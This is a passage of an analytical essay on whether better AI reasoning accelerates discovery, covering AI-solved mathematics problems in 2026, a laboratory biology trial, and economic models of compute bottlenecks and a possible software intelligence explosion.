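AI models often use the extra time to consider more possibilities. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), AI agents had to find a model that explained some data. The median number of candidate models they reported considering was three at low effort, four at the default and six at maximum. A wider search helps only if the agent can recognise the right candidate.

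### AI help in a physical laboratory

All these experiments took place on computers, where an agent can carry out a well-described experiment without any physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested AI help in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to have access to either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, and gave them eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the other group. The difference was not significant.

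The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. It also used models from mid-2025. One of them, OpenAI's o3, has a compute multiplier of 0.08 in TasteVal, compared with 2.3 for Opus 5.5, so the result may be a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 could do for the same people.

The trial also gave participants an adviser rather than changing the reasoner. They still had to ask it the right questions, recognise bad answers and do all the practical work themselves, whereas TasteVal's Researchers could leave that work to a competent Coder. Even perfect advice might have made little difference in Hong and colleagues' laboratory if beginners' practical skills were the bottleneck.

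## Mathematics in 2026 as a test with little equipment

Mathematicians need time, thought and other people's papers, most of which are online. They don't need the practical skills that may have held back the beginners in Hong and colleagues' laboratory. If better reasoning speeds up discovery anywhere, it should do so in mathematics, where a shortage of equipment or samples can't hide the effect.

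Mathematicians can also recognise a discovery more reliably than other scientists. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, an author spells out every step in enough detail for a computer to check it. The main remaining risk is that the theorem written in Lean isn't the one mathematicians were asking about. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set their AI agents to work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, some were valid proofs of wrongly translated questions, and many others settled minor questions about sequences of whole numbers. So even in mathematics, counting discoveries requires some judgement of their importance.

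### A sudden break in the record

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim from 1946 about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. In September, another OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

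Three famous cases don't establish a trend, so djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The recent rate is 64 a year, about 70 times the earlier rate of at most 31 in 34 years.

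Ranking by mentions has the advantage that no AI company chose the problems, and that mathematicians had tried hard to solve many of them. But it favours large fields, and conjectures that other papers assume. The 32 solutions also represent fewer than 32 separate ideas, because one method can settle several problems. Alpöge's method, for example, also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis. But even if there were only a third as many breakthroughs as solutions, the rate would have risen more than twentyfold.

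A second ranking, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), uses language models to compare problems in pairs by importance. This measures importance more directly than counting mentions does, but some of the models come from the companies whose results the ranking is used to assess.

djbinder also checked whether AI was mainly finding counterexamples. To disprove a claim about all graphs, one needs only a single graph that violates it, and a fast computer can sometimes find one by searching without much insight. If most of the solutions had been of this kind, computing power would be a good explanation for the break. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, however, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

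### The problems that stayed unsolved

The largest batch of results came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The best known is the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". The Riemann hypothesis says that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line in the middle of a strip. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver of the strip that got ever narrower. The model proved that there are no zeros in the outer quarter of the strip, an eighth on each side.

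OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27 per cent settle special cases. The model therefore made some progress on about 9 per cent of the problems and fully solved about 6 per cent. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the results. Within four days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

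The figure of 4,000 makes the release much more informative than earlier announcements. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many others it had tried. Ten solutions from twelve attempts would suggest a far better reasoner than ten from a thousand.

OpenAI still hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes. With that list, mathematicians could check whether the model did best on questions that few people had worked on. They could also give those problems to the next model to measure its improvement.

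According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues put this very roughly at $100 to $1,000, which covers only the successful attempts. If failures cost as much as successes, the 4,000 attempts cost $400,000 to $4 million in total, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. Even $11,000 is cheap compared with a mathematician's annual salary.

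### More attempts and more money

OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, and OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 open problems. The mathematical literature and the number of mathematicians barely changed in that time. The cause must therefore lie in the AI or in how OpenAI used it, but that leaves several possibilities.

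One is the number of attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem each time it tries, then

chance of at least one solution in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success if it tries a hundred times. In most sciences this would help little, because someone would have to test a hundred answers to find the right one. In mathematics, a computer can reject the wrong proofs with little computation if the model writes them in Lean, so an observer can mistake many mediocre attempts for one excellent attempt.

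OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. If so, repeated attempts explain few of the results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied that people should treat this as unverified until they can use the model to reproduce the results. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't show how many failed proofs came before it.

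Some of the most famous results took much more computing. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis was an exception to the standard procedure, and OpenAI used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing for Navier–Stokes, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* describes. Those two results are therefore much weaker evidence about reasoning than the hundreds that needed little computing.

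A tester can separate the effect of reasoning from that of money by giving a weaker model the same problems and a larger budget. If the weaker model catches up, money was the missing input. First Proof (2026), a project in which mathematicians test AI on research problems, has come close to running this experiment. In October it gave five systems ten problems known to have proofs of at most 12 pages. The systems had 24 hours and no human help, and thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

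| System | Cost for all ten problems | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| System built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download | about $2,000 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra on its own | $36 | 7 |
| ProofCouncil, which runs Astra many times | $1,888 | 9 |

On these problems, spending more money did little to make up for a weaker model. Astra solved seven problems for less than a fiftieth of the cost of running the Kimi system, which solved none. Spending over fifty times as much on Astra added only two more solutions.

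Ten problems is a small sample. A system that could solve a quarter of such problems would still fail all ten about 6 per cent of the time. But chance can't plausibly explain the whole gap between none solved and seven. Kimi K3 may also know less mathematics than Astra, so the gap could partly reflect knowledge. The cleanest test would be to give an older model from the same company the 372 problems from October with ten times the budget, and then a hundred times.

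Other models have already reached some of the same results. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes a user called Sauers whose agents had solved some of the October problems before OpenAI released its answers. The agents ran on publicly available models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol), so those problems didn't require the internal model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University have found a stronger solution than OpenAI's to a harder problem, Navier–Stokes.

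On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they had solved a 47-year-old problem posed by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, according to Levi's column *Математика с ИИ ускорилась* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Such coincidences make it unlikely that the break came from a technique only one company had. They don't help us tell whether reasoning or money caused it, since both companies have a great deal of each.

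### Wider reading

A language model is trained on far more mathematics than any person has read, so it might solve problems by recalling a paper that the specialists missed. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. SoylentNews recounts that GPT-5 had found the answers in existing papers, so the result was useful, but only as a literature search.

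The results of 2026 go well beyond that, though many of them still depend on wide reading. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick was to replace one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He recognised it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he calls the solutions "deeply creative". The model had presumably been trained on his work, but any mathematician could have read it too, and seeing that the trick would help with two such different problems took more than knowing about it.

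Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* said in July that even the most impressive AI results had so far applied known techniques. Later results are harder to classify. The paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis says its contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible, but it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. Alpöge traces the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to an older argument for a simpler version of the problem, and says he and Claude combined that argument with new ideas.

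Broad training data can't easily explain the timing of the break, because earlier models were trained on most of the same papers and couldn't solve these problems. Newer models may recall the papers better or find the relevant part more reliably, which some people would count as knowledge rather than reasoning. A tester could give an older model the papers that a successful proof relied on. Whether it could then finish the proof would show whether it had lacked the right papers or the ability to use them.

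### Choosing the problems beforehand

Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of them obscure. Bloom collected them partly because he expected modern techniques to solve the neglected ones and leave a core of hard problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, though people had solved some of them years earlier. An AI company that picks its successes from such a collection can look impressive without solving anything an expert had seriously tried.

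A list fixed in advance prevents this. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI collected problems from working mathematicians and accepted only those that serious attempts had failed to solve. An editorial board graded each problem from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". At the list's launch in July 2026, every model got four tries at each problem and could write up to a million tokens per try. Understanding AI reported that by August, AI systems had solved 3 of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones.

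Most problems on the list ask for a specific object or algorithm, because Epoch AI wanted a computer to check every answer without a full proof. This biases the list, since AI may be unusually good at such problems. Epoch AI's rough guess is that between 10 and 40 per cent of the problems have no solution, so even a perfect reasoner wouldn't score 100 per cent.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed a second list of 68 problems, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open in August. Five models each had a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four models solved none. Differences in budget or human help can't explain this small gap, but two solutions are too few to say much about its size.

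Astra's 3 per cent and the October model's 6 per cent come from different lists, so they don't show that the newer model is twice as good. OpenAI's 4,000 problems may have been easier or harder on average. To find out, someone would need to run the October model on Bloom's list under the same rules.

Nobody could say that Anthropic had searched for an easy problem and found the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls it the result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. But the proof is a poor test of AI reasoning without human help, because Alpöge, an expert in number theory, guided the work. He had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and chose the case for Claude to extend them to. By his account, Claude then far outpaced him.

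A person may also have been close to a proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft of more than 900 pages without AI, though he says it is far from ready and has problems. If he can repair it, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have come only a little later without Claude, just as statistical mechanics would not have waited long without Einstein, because Gibbs developed it independently. One such coincidence does little to explain the other 31 solutions on djbinder's list.

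Better AI models very likely caused most of the break. Money helped with the most famous problems, and repeated attempts and selection make some announcements look better than they should. But a strong model cheaply solved problems that a weaker model couldn't solve with far more money, and djbinder's list consists of problems that people had discussed for years. In mathematics, then, a better reasoner can probably at least double the rate of discovery with the same literature and budget, which is the strong claim. It is unclear how much of a model's advantage is reasoning and how much is knowledge.

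### Solutions without understanding

Many mathematicians say a solved problem is not much of a discovery if nobody understands the solution. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 Fields Medalists published an open letter warning that companies using open problems to test their models could shut down lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed the letter.

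One argument is that a hard problem is useful mainly for what people learn while trying to solve it. Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, and his group was making about one breakthrough a year. In Daily Maverick's *Has the kingdom of mathematics fallen?* (2026), he compares the work to slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton, only for a company to dynamite the site and hand over the bones. Each breakthrough might also have helped with other problems.

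The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example, because Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable proof. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that the code doesn't answer it. Even a readable paper may not explain the proof that the computer checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks that the code does solve the problem, but a mathematician who worked through the paper would have studied a different argument from the one in the code.

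If progress depends on human understanding, this resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's production-progress paradox, with proofs in place of papers. Fakti.bg's *Модел на OpenAI реши 50-годишен проблем по информатика* describes one case. In November, OpenAI published a long paper on how fast computers can multiply matrices. Two researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that one intermediate step implied that a circuit for checking whether a list contains a repeated item must grow faster than the list. Computer scientists had been looking for a result of this kind since the early 1970s. OpenAI hadn't mentioned the implication, and Zamir said it wasn't clear whether anyone at the company had noticed it.

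In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) thinks that understanding can come afterwards, and he expects mathematicians to put the ideas in the October papers to many new uses once they understand them. Some early evidence supports this. Within a week of the unit distance result, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Mathematicians have also started a project on Terence Tao's blog to rewrite the Riemann proof so that people can follow it, and others have cut the proof's code from 17 million lines to 300,000.

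Whether any of this slows discovery depends on whether people or AI models make the next discovery. If people do, they have to understand the last result first, so their reading speed limits the rate of discovery. If AI models can build on one another's proofs, human understanding may matter a great deal for its own sake but hardly affect that rate. Four other papers in the October release already cite the paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

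Willison quotes Tao, a Fields medallist, as saying that AI is mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" and that they may become scarce. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that mathematicians usually come up with new conjectures while struggling with old ones, so if AI removes the struggle, it may also remove the source of new problems.

AI could pose the questions too. Mowshowitz thinks nobody can yet show that AI makes better conjectures than people, but that this probably won't take long. Until then, good questions could become the bottleneck in mathematics. A shortage of them would also make later measurements harder to interpret. djbinder's top 100 now has at most 68 unsolved problems, and these are probably harder on average than the solved ones, so the rate of solutions could fall next year even if the models keep improving.

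### How far the result carries

Mathematics shows what better reasoning can do when almost nothing else is in short supply, but most sciences have other shortages. If thinking became 70 times as fast in a field where it takes up a tenth of a project's time, the project would go only about 1.1 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The 70-fold figure is a generous estimate of the gain from better reasoning, since it also reflects extra computing and attempts.

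Theoretical computer science is close to mathematics in this respect, and AI has had similar successes there. Physics is less like mathematics. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens and failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. A single failure proves little, but even a success would have left physicists with a theory to test, because experiments have to decide between equally consistent theories.

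The new theorems may help other sciences indirectly, for example through faster algorithms. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some to emerge once people understand the ideas. However, Understanding AI raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence that solves the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

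One reason to expect a difference is that when a model writes a proof in Lean, software can immediately check whether each step is valid, and developers can train the model on millions of these results. The antibiotic institute has no such checker. To learn whether a compound kills bacteria without harming the patient, it has to make the compound and wait for the results of a trial.

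## Whether better reasoning can replace computing power in AI research

AI research falls between mathematics and antibiotic research in how much it depends on experiments. A researcher who thinks of a better way to train a language model doesn't need bacteria or patients to test it, and she can often score the result automatically. But she does have to train a model, and large experiments take a great deal of computing power. Thought and computing power are the two main inputs, so much of the dispute is over whether σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is above 1. If it is, enough reasoning can make up for a shortage of computing power.

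The value of σ matters more in AI research than in other fields because the research also improves the AI systems that do it. Forecasters therefore ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating on existing chips, a scenario they call a software intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when that could happen. In their model, as in Jones's, φ measures how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress. Another exponent, λ, allows for duplicated work, so doubling research effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. If σ is above 1, a runaway requires φ + λ to be above 1, which earlier studies of software found possible. If σ is below 1, φ alone must be above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because progress would then run away even with a constant number of human researchers and no help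 from AI.

### Inferring σ from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of AI companies. Suppose a company wants a certain amount of research at the lowest cost, and can either hire people at a wage w or rent computing at a price r. At the cheapest mix, one more dollar buys the same amount of research either way. Otherwise the company could save money by moving a dollar from one to the other. With the averaging formula from Jones's model, that condition becomes

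K/H = (c × w/r)^σ

Here K is the computing used for research, H is the number of staff, and c is a constant that reflects how heavily research relies on computing. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

The slope of the line is σ, so anyone who knows wages, computing prices, staff numbers and computing use can estimate it.

A company that buys much more computing per researcher when computing gets cheaper must be able to use it in place of people. Suppose the price of computing halves while wages stay the same. If σ is 2, the company buys four times as much computing per researcher, and its spending on computing doubles relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, it buys only 41 per cent more per researcher, and its spending on computing falls by 29 per cent relative to wages.

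Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and computing prices from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

### Two answers from the same data

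With raw computing as the input, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes computing and people strong substitutes. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, because a method that helps a small model sometimes fails on a big one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version in which the input is the number of such experiments a company can afford, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra thought adds nothing without extra experiments.

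The answers differ because computing became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth but the largest models need a thousand times as many calculations, an experiment of that size costs a hundred times as much as before. As these prices changed, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If they were buying calculations, they bought far more as the price fell, so calculations must be good substitutes for people. If they were buying large experiments, they spent more on them even as the price rose, which suggests that people couldn't replace those experiments.

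| Data used | σ with raw computing | σ with large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as similar, but the 0.89 estimate is below 1, so calculating prices differently is enough to turn substitutes into complements. They don't commit to either the version that uses raw computing or the one that allows for the size of the largest models. The data are better for raw computing. But if raw computing were the right input, allowing for model size shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed enormously.

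The weakest part of the data is the figure for research computing. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. The ratio has probably changed over time. If it were fixed, a wrong value would affect only the constant in the equation. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on computing bottlenecks, guesses that OpenAI's biggest training runs in 2015 used far less than a tenth of its computing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one, where Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three, although the two figures may define research differently.

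The constant ratio weakens the estimate for large experiments the most. The number of these experiments a company can run is its research computing divided by the computing that its largest models need. If research computing is always a third of what those models need, that number never changes, so the data contain no variation in the input that the estimate is about.

The staff figures also include people who do no research. Wages, chip performance and model size mostly changed steadily over the decade, so it is hard to separate their effects with only 27 observations. Most importantly for the return to reasoning, Whitfill and Wu count every employee as equal. Their σ describes the effect of hiring more people, and better people might replace computing more easily. Cunningham's group, which includes both Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software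 intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, say that the whole debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

### How low the ceiling might be

There is no good estimate of σ for AI research, so people borrow one from elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* points to a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. It argues that if AI research is similar, runaway progress from software alone would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. AI would then have to help make more chips, which would mean working throughout the supply chain.

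Of the kinds of software Epoch AI has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental computing and the fastest progress, each at about three to four times a year. That suggests that experiments matter, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't show how easily reasoning could replace them. Programming libraries and other tools have also automated much of researchers' work without an explosion in progress. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* predicts that shortages of real-world data will slow things down too. But Epoch AI admits that its evidence is poor and that σ in AI research might be 1 or more.

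Davidson replied to Epoch AI in the Forethought note. He asked how much faster AI software could improve with unlimited reasoning and today's computing, assuming that the two matter equally at the start. The ceiling on the speedup is 2^(−1/θ). Manufacturing's σ of 0.7 corresponds to a θ of about −0.4, which gives a ceiling of roughly 6 times, and a θ of −0.2 gives 32 times. The ceilings in the table are Davidson's, and the other entries apply the same formula.

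| Reasoning, compared with today | Speed of progress at θ = −0.4 | At θ = −0.2 | At θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 6 | 32 | no limit |

Davidson thinks θ in AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and concludes that computing power probably won't limit an acceleration until it is well under way. The table supports this for the first hundredfold increase in reasoning. After a thousandfold increase, progress is already three times as fast at θ = 0 as at θ = −0.2, so computing power would become a limit somewhat earlier than he suggests.

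Davidson doubts economic estimates of θ in general, and he also has reasons specific to AI for expecting weaker bottlenecks. When researchers make training twice as efficient, they can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips, so software progress eases the shortage of computing power. A sceptic could object that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that those models keep growing. Davidson replies that, if so, progress should already have slowed, because the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years.

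He also thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible, which rules out a θ much below −0.3. He argues that with unlimited reasoning, a company could run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones early, speed up every part of its code and come up with better ideas to test. A washing-machine factory has fewer such options. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, so it can't replace an estimate from data.

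His most direct evidence about better reasoners is a survey of eight AI researchers. They were asked how fast progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one, and their median guess was six times as fast. That is three times the gain the strong claim requires. But eight people were guessing about their own profession, and a company's best researcher may also be its most experienced, so the gain may come partly from experience rather than better reasoning.

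Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on the note, criticized the formula itself. The computing available for AI experiments has grown about a hundred-million-fold in thirteen years, and human effort perhaps a thousand-fold or ten-thousand-fold. If the two were strong complements, adding more of one of them should long ago have stopped helping much, yet companies still pay heavily for both. He also argued that a company with the same chips as OpenAI would surely make much slower progress if its employees thought a tenth as fast and its best researcher were only as good as OpenAI's median. It would be a strange coincidence, he argued, if the gains from faster and better thinking stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff.

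Davidson accepted that this was a strong objection if the input is raw computing. It is weaker if the input is large experiments, because their number has changed much less. The argument about the ceiling and the estimate of σ therefore both depend on how much a small experiment can reveal about a large model. Whitfill and Wu's equations include a number for this. If results from models a thousandth of the full size carry over, a company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat the number as fixed, but a better reasoner might learn more from small models. Reasoning would then replace computing even if σ were 0.

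Davidson put the chance of a large software explosion at 10 to 40 per cent. He meant gains within a year, without new hardware, equivalent to at least a 100,000-fold increase in the computing power used for training.

### What the 2026 models say must be measured

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ. In their model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

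Each term is an elasticity. The return to research is how much more efficient AI algorithms become when research effort rises. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and estimate the effect of efficiency on the index at 6.5. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

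They compared this with the experience of Anthropic's staff. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025. At that time, the measured benefit of AI to programmers was close to zero. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach it.

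Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the gain from each new model has been rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold. If computing for experiments becomes scarce, the middle term will fall again, by an amount that depends on σ.

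An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training efficiency depends on two algorithms, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that algorithm uses very little computing power, the other accounts for almost all the computing power used, and improving the first one further makes little difference. An algorithm that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency can, at most, become twice as efficient. AI might also speed up work that computers can check, such as optimising code, without getting much better at anything else.

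They ask companies for measurements of the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the split of research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They also suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling both helps far more than doubling either one, the two are probably complements.

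*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research centre GovAI, presents a model in which two things have to improve quickly enough: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the amount of work it does per unit of computing. If AI becomes more efficient but can't take over new tasks, the tasks left to people slow research down. As AI takes over more tasks, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more work unless efficiency also improves.

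Tadepalli turns each requirement into a ratio that has to exceed 1. For efficiency, he divides its growth rate (0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale) by that of research staff (0.86) and gets 1.07. For the spread to new tasks, he gets 3.45, based on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. When he varied all the inputs within the range of published estimates, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of simulations. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate that probability.

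The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than any other factor. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress, but it happened in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli therefore most wants to know how quickly the cost of running AI at a given level of performance is falling. Published estimates of that rate differ about tenfold.

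His model leaves out computing for experiments, so it can't be used to tell whether a shortage of it would stop an explosion. It also counts AI that chooses research directions better than any human only as a gain in efficiency, so a forecast that depends on better judgement needs support from another source.

### Taste in place of computing

TasteVal comes closest to directly measuring how far reasoning can replace computing, because it tracks how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given result. A low σ is less of an obstacle when taste improves, because better judgement gets more out of the same scarce computing. However, a compute multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same chip. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that this isn't the same as needing half as many chips, because a longer run gives a researcher more rounds of learning from results, while extra chips only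 allow more experiments in each round.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecast by the AI Futures Project. In that forecast, improvements in research taste alone can be enough to make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last. The result depends heavily on how fast taste improves as models become more capable. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecast's creators, had set that rate at one doubling about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025.

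Replacing 8 with 4.6 raises the share of simulations with a runaway driven by taste alone from 51 to 88 per cent. The median date for AI far beyond human ability moves from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability that such AI arrives before 2030 rises from 46 to 69 per cent.

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, and it depends on several assumptions. The trend has to continue for as long as the forecast runs, although each doubling took 15.7 points before December 2025. Taste also has to improve as fast in real AI research as it does in their small tasks, even though real research uses thousands of chips and has no quick, reliable score. The skills that TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, have to keep pace. All the other settings are Kokotajlo's from August 2026.

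Even if all of that holds, the 4.6 has a 95 per cent interval of 3.1 to 8.8, which includes the 8 that Kokotajlo had already assumed. The rise from 51 to 88 per cent therefore shows how sensitive the forecast is to how fast taste improves. TasteVal has not yet measured that speed precisely enough to decide between the two figures.

Jaffe and Sherburn also added taste to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who had left it for later work. If AI ran all the experiments and no research money went to people, progress would keep accelerating on its own over most of the plausible range. If people still received a third of the money, this would happen only under favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. Automating the last human tasks matters as much here as in Jones's model.

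### Share of the work and rate of progress

Anthropic publishes more than most companies about how it uses AI in its own research. Its *When AI builds itself* says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that this is speeding up its work. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that a securities filing put daily code contributions per engineer at over 45 times their 2024 level.

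Neither number measures how much faster research goes. Suppose that writing code used to take 40 per cent of a researcher's time. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes her ten times as fast at coding, her work as a whole goes about 1.6 times as fast, and a 45-fold speedup in coding still gives only about 1.6. One guess, from a post on Redwood Research's blog, is that engineers whose AI writes 90 per cent of their code are less than twice as productive, because they use AI to produce a lot of code that they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to write.

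Anthropic has also tried to measure how far AI has automated its research as a whole. As Tadepalli describes, it divided the work of developing its models into 378 categories, weighted them by the staff time they take, and used ratings by its own models to judge how automated each one was. Anthropic published the estimate in September 2026. It found that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, with people supervising all of it.

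If that 26 per cent took no time and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because Claude may lead some work that nobody would otherwise have done. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog considers such shares nearly useless because having AI changes what a company chooses to work on.

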